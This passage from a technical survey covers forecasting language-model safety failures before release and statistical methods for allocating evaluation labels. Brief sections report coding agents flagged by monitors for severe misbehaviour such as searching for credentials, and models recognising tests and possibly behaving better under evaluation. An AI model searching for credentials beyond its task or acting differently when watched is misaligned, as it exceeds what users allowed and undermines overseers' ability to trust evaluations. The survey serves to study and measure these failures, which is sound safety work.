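An evaluator can remove some of the environment's bias by also simulating the old model. The corrected forecast is the old model's real rate multiplied by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. For hate, the simulated rate was 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The corrected forecast for GPT-5.4 is about 31, which is closer to the actual rate of 39.0 than the uncorrected forecast of 25.1. Over the nine disallowed-content categories that have challenging prompts, the correction reduces the typical error only slightly, from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. It works only if a flaw in the environment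 affects both models alike.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model then saw a real run and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access.

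OpenAI used this method for GPT-6 Astra, running it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The total fell even though flags for searching for credentials became more common. OpenAI regards the result mainly as evidence about internal use, because its staff's tasks differ from its customers'.

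Replacing the tools with canned responses takes fewer resources. *Screen Before You Serve*, a 2026 paper on customer-service agents, describes a setup like this that ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them.

The setup in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) replaces every tool that stores or changes data, so it doesn't test delays, stored data or side effects. Read-only tools, such as a knowledge-base search, can stay connected to the real systems.

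The surrounding software matters even for a plain chatbot. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two clinical assistants built on one model. One answers a question about drug interactions directly, and the other is instructed to ask about the patient's history first. In the paper's experiment with three models, a prompt telling the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score to the maximum and left another's unchanged. An evaluator therefore can't test a model under one set of instructions and adjust the result for another.

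### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of runs from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. OpenAI puts the figure for simulated traffic at 5.1%. The model's reasoning suggests it relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

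These figures measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked. Models raise the possibility unprompted much less often, but the contrast between tests and real conversations is similar. In 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations.

The match is looser for newer models working as agents. OpenAI found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's simulated coding runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, against 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so some of the gap may reflect Astra's own habits. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says test awareness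 can be triggered by tools that return errors or a file that has changed since the model last read it. Both happen in real use, so removing them would make the simulation less faithful.

### What has to stay the same

Deployment simulation assumes that the next users will resemble the last ones. This assumption was easier to satisfy for the GPT-5 models because they followed one another within months and did similar jobs. Williams and colleagues warn that their results may not hold after a large change in what a model can do. They also suspect that the most recent traffic would have given better forecasts than the long windows they used.

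If the users stay the same but their mix of requests changes, the evaluator can adapt the forecast by labelling each sampled conversation with its stratum, finding the simulated failure rate $f_k$ for each stratum, and computing $F(q)$ for every mix $q$ in the shift set.

A new model may also attract new uses that appear rarely or never in old conversations. For example, ChatGPT traffic from before the April 2026 image model would have contained too few image requests. The evaluator has to write or collect inputs for such uses separately.

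The third assumption is that traffic left out of the sample fails about as often as the traffic in it. The ChatGPT study excluded business accounts, the developer interface, the Codex coding agent, temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so its forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. Suppose a simulation finds 20 failures per 100,000 replies in the 70% of traffic that it covers. If failures are five times as common in the other 30%, the overall rate is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 100, or 44 per 100,000. The evaluator can't rule this out from the sample, but where privacy rules allow, they can grade a few hundred conversations from each excluded group, which would reveal a large difference in common failures. Failures too rare to appear in the sample can't be forecast even for the covered traffic.

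### Without access to logs

Outside evaluators seldom have private logs, but they can continue public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 random conversations from WildChat. Forecasts from WildChat missed the real failure rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. When used to predict which of two models would have the lower failure rate, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

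An outsider usually can't see the model's private reasoning either. The average error on the misconduct categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when this reasoning was hidden from the grader, but the difference could be due to chance.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) added two more models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat forecasts and real rates. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The forecasts are accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too rough to check a model against a pass mark.

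WildChat is least suited to evaluating agents. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents as in the rest. They also report an average error factor of 3.6 for the eight misconduct categories, which include those six, so the two figures can't be the same kind of average. Errors are plausibly larger in the agent-relevant categories, but it is unclear by how much.

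Companies can't share their logs, but public conversations allow comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four developers on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag anything it judged misaligned. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating high-stakes test scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures. They got nearly the same ranking with a different judge, but it was also an OpenAI model, so both judges may favor OpenAI's style.

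### When no dataset fits

Sometimes there is no suitable public dataset either. A Norwegian agency choosing a model for public services would find no safety benchmark in Norwegian for that purpose. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) proposes writing a fixed set of scenarios, each describing a concern about the deployment. One language model, the auditor, plays the user in a short conversation with the model under test. Another, the judge, rates the outcome from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The score is the average rating, rescaled to 0–100, and is reported with the share of critical failures because a good average can hide them.

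Since there are no correct answers to compare with, Gautam and colleagues check the instrument in three ways. They first compare ordinary models with copies altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. A random run of the ordinary model outscored a random run of the altered copy with a probability of 0.89 to 1.00, depending on the models.

In an experiment that varied all three models, the model under test had the most influence on the score. On a scale where 1 means that a factor explains all the variation left over by the others, its influence was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The auditor needs particular care because a very strong one makes every safe model fail, which erases the differences between them.

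The last check is whether repeated runs agree. For ordinary models, a single run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed by 0.9. The 0.9-point difference is less reassuring than it seems, because the ten-run average includes those same nine runs. With independent runs of the same spread, this overlap alone would produce the same drop. The ten-run average for one scenario would still be about 2.8 points from its long-run value, though averaging over many scenarios reduces the error in the overall score.

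In the Norwegian example, Gautam and colleagues compared two families of open models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios. At the largest size, Borealis scored 6.0 points higher and failed critically in 15.3% of runs, against 22.8% for Gemma. In the scenarios about language, however, its critical failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's.

The choice between them therefore depends on the mix of scenarios in deployment, which nobody measured. The published scores implicitly give the four categories (healthcare, public sector, safety and language) equal weight. With that weighting, Borealis has fewer critical failures overall, and this would change only if language scenarios made up more than about three quarters of the total. The agency can judge whether such a large share is likely, but its staff must also judge whether the 36 scenarios describe the right concerns, because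 none of the three checks can establish that.

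## Dividing the labelling budget among kinds of input

Prompts and model outputs are usually cheap, but a trustworthy grade, or label, may take an hour of a specialist's time. An evaluator with thousands of sampled prompts and money for 400 labels has to decide which outputs to have graded, and the best choice depends on the mix of inputs the model will receive in use.

### One known mix

Suppose the evaluator buys $n_k$ labels in stratum $k$ at a cost of $c_k$ each. Let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of the grades in that stratum, which for pass/fail grades is $\sqrt{f_k(1-f_k)}$. The variance of the estimated overall failure rate is then

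$$V(q) = \sum_k \frac{q_k^2 \sigma_k^2}{n_k} .$$

One more label in stratum $k$ reduces this variance by about $q_k^2\sigma_k^2/n_k^2$, so one more dollar reduces it by $q_k^2\sigma_k^2/(c_k n_k^2)$. In the best allocation this reduction is the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving a dollar from one stratum to another would help. Solving for $n_k$ gives

$$n_k \propto \frac{q_k \sigma_k}{\sqrt{c_k}} .$$

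This is called Neyman allocation. The support assistant fails on 5% of billing requests and 20% of technical ones, so the standard deviations are 0.218 and 0.4. If 80% of requests are billing and 20% are technical, and labels cost the same for both, the formula assigns 274 of 400 labels to billing and 126 to technical. The standard error of the overall failure rate is then 1.27 percentage points, compared with 1.32 if the evaluator divides the labels in proportion to traffic, 320 to 80.

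The gain is small because the standard deviation of a pass/fail grade stays between 0.4 and 0.5 for any failure rate from 20% to 80%. Neyman allocation helps more when the model almost never fails in some large strata, or when labelling costs differ a lot between strata. If a technical label costs four times as much as a billing label, the evaluator should halve the ratio of technical to billing labels that the equal-cost formula gives.

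The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations before labelling. *Position* (2025) proposes spending part of the budget on a small sample of equal size from every stratum, then using the estimated standard deviations to allocate the rest. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead keeps updating the estimates as labels arrive. With either method, a small early sample can be misleading. A pilot of 20 billing labels has a 36% chance of containing no failures, in which case the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula allocates no more labels to billing. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each stratum's pilot keeps the estimate above zero.

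An AI judge's scores can also help predict where human grades will vary. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) used them to set the number of human labels per stratum on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. This reduced the mean squared error by 3% with one judge and 7% with another. An evaluator without reliable information about the standard deviations therefore loses fairly little by labelling in proportion to traffic, as long as the mix is known.

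### Several possible mixes

When the mix is uncertain, the evaluator can list the possible mixes and choose the minimax allocation, which has the smallest worst-case variance across them. This allocation also minimises the worst-case variance over all blends of the listed mixes. For a fixed allocation, $V(q)$ is a sum of squares of the shares with positive coefficients, so it is convex and its maximum over all blends occurs at one of the listed mixes.

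Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, derives minimax designs for several objectives. When the aim is to minimise the largest variance, the allocation is

$$n_k \propto \frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{c_k}} \sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j \big(q_k^{(j)}\big)^2} ,$$

where the weights $\lambda_j$ add up to one and are positive only for mixes that tie for worst. Standard optimisation software can find them.

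Sometimes the minimax allocation is the Neyman allocation for a single mix. Suppose the support assistant may face either 80% billing and 20% technical requests or a 60/40 mix. Neyman allocation for the 60/40 mix assigns 180 labels to billing requests and 220 to technical ones. The standard error is 1.45 points if the 60/40 mix occurs and 1.41 if the 80/20 mix does. No allocation can improve on 1.45 for the 60/40 mix, so this one is minimax. The Neyman allocation for the 80/20 mix would have a standard error of 1.63 points if the 60/40 mix occurred.

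Hait's example has four strata, three possible mixes and 400 labels. Each label compares two models on the same prompt and is 1, 0 or −1, depending on which model did better. Hait measures uncertainty by the width $\sum_k q_k\sigma_k/\sqrt{n_k}$, which adds up the strata's separate uncertainties and omits the constant that sets the confidence level.

| | Stratum 1 | Stratum 2 | Stratum 3 | Stratum 4 | Worst-case width |
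|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in mix 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | |
| Share in mix 2 | 10% | 55% | 20% | 15% | |
| Share in mix 3 | 15% | 10% | 55% | 20% | |
| Standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.97 | |
| Labels, tuned to mix 1 | 128 | 115 | 80 | 77 | 0.0814 |
| Labels, tuned to mix 2 | 35 | 194 | 84 | 87 | 0.0788 |
| Labels, tuned to mix 3 | 49 | 66 | 174 | 111 | 0.0904 |
| Labels, equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0815 |
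| Labels, minimax | 38 | 162 | 109 | 91 | 0.0734 |

Equal allocation would need about 23% more labels here to match the minimax design's worst-case width. It puts 100 labels in stratum 1, where grades vary little. That stratum is large only in mix 1, and the minimax design gives mix 1 a width of 0.068 with 38 labels there. Mixes 2 and 3 are harder to estimate precisely because more than half of their traffic comes from strata with more variable grades. The minimax design gives both a width of 0.0734, and mix 1 has almost no influence on the design.

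Because the width adds standard deviations instead of variances, the best allocation for a single mix is proportional to $(q_k\sigma_k)^{2/3}$, which is more even than Neyman's. An evaluator who only needs the overall average should minimise its standard error instead. Doing so for the same three mixes gives about 30, 174, 120 and 76 labels, with a worst-case standard error of 0.0433. Hait's minimax design, which has a different objective, would raise this only slightly, to 0.0441, whereas equal allocation would raise it to 0.0533.

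### One pooled estimate or a guarantee for each stratum

Hait's width is the right measure for an evaluator who wants a separate interval for each stratum and wants all of them to hold at once. The evaluator can then publish a result for every stratum and compute a valid range for any mix of strata, including one not listed in advance. A pooled estimate gives one interval for one mix chosen in advance, and that interval is narrower because chance errors in different strata partly cancel.

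With $J$ strata of equal size and variability, if $N$ pooled labels give a margin of error of $r/\sqrt N$, then $N/J$ labels in one stratum give a margin of $r\sqrt{J/N}$. Averaging $J$ equal margins leaves the margin unchanged, so the overall range is $\sqrt J$ times as wide as the pooled one, and matching the pooled width takes $J$ times as many labels. These factors are lower bounds, because the evaluator must also widen each interval for all $J$ to hold together 95% of the time. With 57 strata and normal intervals, the two effects together make the range about 13 times as wide.

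Hait measured how much labelling this takes on PromptEval, a public dataset of 15 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, each asked with 100 prompt templates. Hait replayed the recorded answers, drawing questions at random until the intervals showed that the best model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, was better than the runner-up. Hait did this for three mixes: equal weight for every subject, weight by number of questions, and double weight for scientific subjects.

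| Mix | Median comparisons, separate intervals | Median comparisons, one pooled interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects equal | 30,385 | 305 |
| Weighted by questions | 23,985 | 305 |
| Science doubled | 27,585 | 305 |

The figures for separate intervals are for the best of six allocation rules, which saved 6% to 27% compared with equal allocation. In this replay, whether to give guarantees for each subject mattered far more than how to divide the labels. The 99% saving is specific to a case with many strata and a gap of about ten points between the models. Hait also points out that adding up separate intervals is deliberately conservative, and that other stratified methods give a sharper overall result when nobody needs the separate intervals.

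An audit often needs a finding that covers several mixes, such as that one model is better under every listed mix. The evaluator can draw one sample, reweight it to each mix, and report the finding only if every mix's interval supports it. Each interval can use the full 5% error rate, because a false finding is false for at least one mix, and the evaluator would report it only if that mix's interval were wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. In the replay, this took a median of 285 comparisons for all three mixes, against 185 to 205 for a single mix. Reporting intervals for the three differences that all hold at once took 445.

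When one sample serves several mixes, sampling each stratum in proportion to its largest share in any listed mix keeps the importance weights small. The largest weight then equals the sum of those largest shares, and no other design can make it smaller. For the four strata above, the sum is 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.20 = 1.85. This rule does not account for differences in variability among strata, so it suits an evaluator who knows little about them.

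Unlike ordinary 95% intervals, all the intervals in the replay remain valid when the evaluator checks the results after every batch and stops once they are clear. Hait simulated two equally good models and checked an ordinary interval after every batch. It wrongly showed the first model to be better in 16.4% of runs, whereas a single planned check would have done so in 2.5%. Stopping early can also change the best allocation. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) studies tests that accumulate evidence like winnings from bets, and shows that Neyman allocation may seldom label the prompts that most limit how much such a test can stake. Allocation is a different problem when the evaluator hopes to find no failures in an audit, because the estimated standard deviations are then all zero.

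### Choosing individual prompts

Two prompts in the same stratum can differ greatly in how likely the model is to fail on them. Active testing predicts these differences with a surrogate, a model that takes less compute to run. The evaluator runs the surrogate on the whole pool of unlabelled prompts to predict the loss, a numerical measure of how bad an output is, for each prompt. The evaluator then draws prompts for labelling with probability proportional to their predicted loss, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

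If the predictions were perfect, every weighted loss would be the same and one label would reveal the average. Real predictions are imperfect, but the weights keep the estimate unbiased as long as every prompt has some chance of selection. For the $m$-th of $M$ labels, drawn with probability $\pi_m$ from a pool that started with $N$ prompts, the weight is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,\pi_m} - 1\right).$$

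Under random sampling, every weight is 1. With 100 labels and a pool of 1,000 prompts, the first prompt drawn has a weight of 0.55 if its chance of selection was twice that under random sampling, and 1.90 if it was half.

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the compute the method needs enough to make it practical for language models. Their surrogate learns from a few labelled examples in its prompt and needs no further training. They tested versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3, both now old, mostly on classifying short texts by sentiment, subjectivity or hate speech. Across four such datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared estimation error was 32%, so random sampling would need roughly 47% more labels to do as well. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times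 its size.

Active testing did badly on SST-2, a set of film reviews, when the 70-billion-parameter Llama model served as its own surrogate. The cause was wrong labels in the dataset. Of the 45 examples with the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled. The surrogate was confident about these examples, so active testing rarely selected them, and when it did select one, that example had both a very large loss and a very large weight. Removing high-loss examples from the pool solved the problem, but an evaluator can't do this with new prompts, because their loss is unknown until someone labels them.

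The gains may not carry over to models that write out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the weighting method to such answers and found that it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate was often confident where the tested model was not, which put large weights on bad results.

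They had more success using the surrogate only to define strata. It answers each prompt ten times, and the evaluator sorts prompts by how much the answers differ in meaning. One stratum contains the prompts whose ten answers all agree, and four more contain the rest. The number of labels in a stratum of size $N_h$ is proportional to

$$N_h\big(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\big),$$

where $p_h$ is the average share of answers that agree with the most common one. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no stratum gets labels at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. A mistaken surrogate can therefore do only limited damage.

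This method reached the same accuracy as random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels. For GPT-5.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. In a test on general-knowledge questions, its mean squared error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's, compared with 91.4% when labels were allocated in proportion to stratum size. With 100 labels, the method beat the ideal Neyman allocation for the same strata, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. All four benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the savings for open-ended writing are unknown.

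An evaluator who expects the mix of inputs to change should divide the budget among strata before choosing individual prompts. Active testing is tuned to the pool it draws from, and it selects few of the prompts that the surrogate predicts will be easy. If those prompts come mostly from one language or client, and that group grows after release, the estimate will depend on a few heavily weighted labels.

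### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, analyse the same danger for a related estimator. It starts with a cheap grader's verdict on every output and corrects it with the errors found in the labelled ones. If $Y_i$ is the true grade, $\hat Y_i$ is the cheap grade, $\pi_i$ is the probability of labelling output $i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the evaluator labels it and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

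$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat Y_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat Y_i)\right).$$

The part of the estimate's variance that depends on which outputs are labelled is proportional to the average of $e_i^2/\pi_i$, where $e_i^2$ is the expected squared error of the proxy grade on output $i$ and $\pi_i$ is the probability of labelling that output. It is therefore best to make $\pi_i$ proportional to $e_i$. If the evaluator badly underestimates $e_i$ for some outputs, their $\pi_i$ will be too small and the variance can become very large.

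Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs and can pay for 500 labels. The cheap grader is confident about 9,000 outputs and unsure about 1,000. Its scores imply that it is wrong on 0.25% of the confident group and 25% of the unsure group, so the company labels the unsure outputs at ten times the rate of the others. The next table gives the part of the variance that depends on the labels, relative to random sampling, both if the scores are right and if the grader is actually wrong on 10% of the confident group.

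| Method | Labels, confident group | Labels, unsure group | Variance if scores are right | Variance if scores are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 450 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trust the scores | 237 | 263 | 0.33 | 1.53 |
| Equal blend of the two | 343 | 157 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
| Robust blend | 425 | 75 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Trusting the scores reduces the variance by two thirds if they are right but increases it by half if they are wrong. The robust blend, which is 88% random sampling, has a lower variance than random sampling in both cases. It minimises the larger of the two variances. Li and colleagues apply the same rule to every set of errors within a certain distance of the estimated ones, and pick the blend whose worst variance is lowest. Their default blend multiplies powers of the two sampling probabilities instead of averaging them, because this worked best on their survey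 data.

Li and colleagues prove that the best blend of random sampling and sampling by score is at least as precise as either alone, provided that the sample is large and the evaluator can estimate the best blend accurately. In three of their experiments, GPT-4o labelled text for political bias, politeness or misinformation and stated its confidence in each label. Sampling by stated confidence often produced wide intervals, while the robust blend was essentially never worse than either alternative. The method depends on how much error in the scores the evaluator allows for. If the allowance is too small, the method offers little protection against bad scores, and if it is too large, the result is close to random sampling. Li and colleagues set the allowance by cross-validation on an initial labelled sample, which counts towards the budget.

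Setting a minimum selection probability is a cruder safeguard, but it needs no estimate of the errors. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, draw a small fraction of their labels at random and the rest by active testing. If that fraction is a tenth, every prompt's selection probability is at least a tenth of what it would be under random sampling, so no weight can exceed ten. They also use cheap predictions to correct the estimate, as Li and colleagues do, but they tested the combined method on tabular data and images, not on language models.

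### Reweighting with cheap signals

Cheap grades can also improve an estimate for a declared deployment mix after random labelling. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* assumes that an evaluator has true labels for a random subset and cheap signals, such as an AI judge's scores, for the whole pool. With a single signal, the estimate is

$$\bar Y_L - \beta\,(\bar S_L - \bar S_T),$$

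where $\bar Y_L$ is the failure rate among the labelled outputs, and $\bar S_L$ and $\bar S_T$ are the average signals in the labelled subset and the whole pool. All three averages use the importance weights for the declared mix. The coefficient $\beta$, estimated from the labelled outputs, reflects how closely the signal follows the true grade.

Suppose the weighted failure rate in the labelled subset is 12%. The judge flags 15% of that subset and 14% of the pool, also weighted, so the subset probably contains slightly too many bad outputs. With a coefficient of 0.6, the corrected estimate is 12 − 0.6 × (15 − 14), or 11.4%. A judge that flags too many outputs everywhere doesn't distort the estimate, because the excess appears in both averages and cancels.

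For a single group of prompts, the gain in precision is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\pi)R^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of the pool with labels and $R^2$ is the share of the variation in true grades that the signals explain. With labels for 5% of the pool and signals that explain half the variation, the estimate is as precise as one from 1.9 times as many labels. The paper's experiments on eight benchmarks found gains of 2.7 to 11 times within groups. By the formula, gains that large require signals that explain at least 63% to 91% of the variation, so an evaluator should check how well their own judge does before counting on them. Those experiments did not test the deployment-weighted version, for which the paper gives only a derivation.

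## Finding the worst reweighting of a labelled test set

Once the test set is labelled, an evaluator can work out which mix in the shift set would give the model its highest failure rate. This is called worst-case reweighting, and it requires no new labels as long as the failure rate within each stratum stays the same when the mix changes.

### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Suppose a travel company's assistant handles five topics. The table shows its error rate on each topic, each topic's share of the reference traffic, and three topic mixes that would raise its overall error rate.

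| Topic | Error rate | Reference mix | Worst fifth | Worst tenth | Worst mix within chi-squared radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 2% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Luggage | 5% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 25.4% |
| Refunds | 10% | 15% | 25% | 0% | 16.8% |
| Visas | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Insurance claims | 40% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 13.8% |
| Overall error rate | | 7.8% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 12.4% |

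To find the worst fifth of traffic, the evaluator starts with the topic that has the highest error rate and adds topics in order until they reach 20% of the total. That takes all of the insurance claims (5%), all of the visa questions (10%) and a third of the refunds (5%). The error rate in this group is (5 × 40 + 10 × 20 + 5 × 10)/20, or 22.5%.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define this quantity for any share $\alpha$ and any measure of loss. In the notation used here, with $f_k$ as the error rate on topic $k$, it is

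$$W_\alpha = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_\alpha} \sum_k q_k f_k ,$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_\alpha$ contains every mix in which no topic's share exceeds $p_k/\alpha$. With many strata or continuous attributes, a search over all these mixes is awkward. The dual form of the problem replaces it with a search over a single number, $\eta$.

To derive it, take any allowed mix and any threshold $\eta$. The error rate equals $\eta$ plus the weighted average of $f_k - \eta$. Dropping the negative terms can only increase this, and so can replacing each remaining $q_k$ with its upper limit, $p_k/\alpha$. Therefore

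$$\sum_k q_k f_k \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_k p_k \max(f_k - \eta,\, 0) .$$

Every threshold gives a ceiling that no allowed mix can exceed. For the worst fifth, a threshold of 5% gives a ceiling of 25%, a threshold of 10% gives 22.5%, and a threshold of 20% gives 25% again. The lowest ceiling is 22.5%, which is exactly the error rate of the group assembled by hand. This always happens, because at the best threshold (the error rate of the last topic to enter the group) neither step in the derivation loses anything. So

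$$W_\alpha = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_k p_k \max(f_k - \eta,\, 0) \Big\} .$$

$W_\alpha$ is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the traffic. Financial analysts call it conditional value-at-risk and use it to describe how much a portfolio loses on its worst days.

An evaluator can start from the pass mark and look for the smallest subpopulation size at which the worst case is still tolerable, a threshold that Li, Namkoong and Xia call $\alpha^\star$. Because $W_\alpha$ falls as $\alpha$ rises, bisection will find it. In the travel example, suppose an error rate of up to 15% is tolerable. A group larger than 30% of traffic must include some luggage questions, so its worst error rate is $(5.5 + 5(\alpha - 0.3))/\alpha$ percent, which equals 15% at $\alpha = 0.4$. So $\alpha^\star = 0.4$, and every subpopulation that makes up at least 40% of traffic passes.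 Equivalently, the assistant passes in any deployment where no topic has grown to more than 2.5 times its reference share. A lower $\alpha^\star$ is better because smaller groups also pass.

### The chi-squared version

A chi-squared shift set has a simpler formula for the worst case. If $\bar f$ is the average error rate in the reference mix and $V = \sum_k p_k (f_k - \bar f)^2$ is the variance across topics, the worst case within radius $\rho$ is

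$$\bar f + \sqrt{\rho V} .$$

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive this in a few lines. Write $w_k = q_k/p_k$ for the importance weights. Moving to the new mix changes the error rate by $\sum_k p_k (w_k - 1)(f_k - \bar f)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of $\sum_k p_k (w_k - 1)^2$ times the square root of $V$. The first sum is the chi-squared divergence, which can't exceed $\rho$. The change reaches its limit when

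$$w_k = 1 + \sqrt{\rho/V}\,(f_k - \bar f),$$

so the worst mix gives each topic extra weight in proportion to how far its error rate is above average.

For the travel assistant, the standard deviation across topics is 9.1 percentage points. A radius of 0.25 adds half of that to the average, which gives a worst case of 12.4%. Bookings get the smallest weight, 0.68. The formula is exact only while every weight is at least zero. The weight for bookings would turn negative at a radius of about 2.5, and beyond that the formula overstates the worst case. It is still an upper bound at any radius, and the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) presents it as one.

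Duchi and Namkoong include a factor of one half in their divergence, so the radius of 0.25 used here is 0.125 under their definition. Radii from two audits can be compared directly only if both audits define the divergence the same way.

A chi-squared set and a subpopulation set can give quite different worst-case error rates even when one contains the other. The chi-squared set with radius 0.25 includes every subpopulation that makes up at least 80% of traffic, and the worst of those has an error rate of 9.3%. The chi-squared set's worst case is three points higher because the set also includes mixes in which a small topic grows a lot, such as one where insurance claims nearly triple their share.

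### Choosing the attributes that may shift

The calculations so far let topics gain or lose share but kept the relative frequencies of questions within each topic fixed. Suppose the evaluator instead ignores topics and reweights the individual graded answers. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the worst mix is the one with the most wrong answers. The worst fifth of traffic contains all of the errors and has an error rate of 7.8/20, or 39%. The worst tenth has an error rate of 78%. For a chi-squared radius of 0.25, the worst error rate is 21.2%, compared with 12.4% when only topics could shift.

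These figures are far too pessimistic, because no group of users sends only the questions that the model gets wrong. They also depend only on the average error rate $\bar f$. The worst-fifth figure is $\bar f / 0.2$, and the chi-squared figure is $\bar f + \sqrt{\rho \bar f(1 - \bar f)}$. A model that fails evenly across topics therefore gets the same figures as one whose failures are all in a single topic, if their averages match.

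Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove a general version of this result for a family of divergences that includes chi-squared. With right-or-wrong scoring, ranking models by their worst case over individually reweighted examples gives the same order as ranking them by average error, except that models whose worst case reaches 100% all tie. For example, suppose a rival to the travel assistant gets 9% of questions wrong in every topic. The travel assistant has the lower average error, 7.8% against 9%, and the lower worst-case error when individual answers are reweighted, 21.2% against 23.3%. When only the topic weights can shift, the rival has the lower worst-case error, 9% against 12.4%.

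Before computing a worst case, an evaluator has to choose which attributes may shift. Language, topic, client and prompt length are natural candidates, because logs usually record them and the people who run the product can say whether their distributions might change.

It helps to use several attributes together. Li, Namkoong and Xia give the example of a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either alone, so an audit that reported results by age and by race separately would have missed the patients for whom the model performed worst. For the worst 5% of a dataset of 4,788 patients, defined by all their recorded characteristics, the prediction loss was up to six times the average. All four kinds of model they tested had this problem to a similar degree.

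The theorem by Hu and colleagues does not apply to graded scores, because they take more than two values. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three AI judges score eleven language models for social harm on 901 prompts, and averaged the worst 5% of each model's scores. They argue that averages hide large differences in this tail, but their published results put the models in almost the same order by mean and by tail. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and they are close on both measures. Even with graded scores, taking the tail over individual prompts added little to the ranking here.

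### The two-stage estimator

An evaluator with five topics and plenty of labels can measure each error rate directly, but with dozens of strata, some measured rates will be high by chance. Suppose a benchmark has 57 subjects with 20 graded questions each, and the model's true error rate is 10% in all of them. The worst tenth of subjects will still show an average error rate above 20%, because the evaluator has selected the subjects where the model happened to make the most errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing a benchmark's worst-decile subject scores next to its mean. Proposals like this need to correct for the selection effect.

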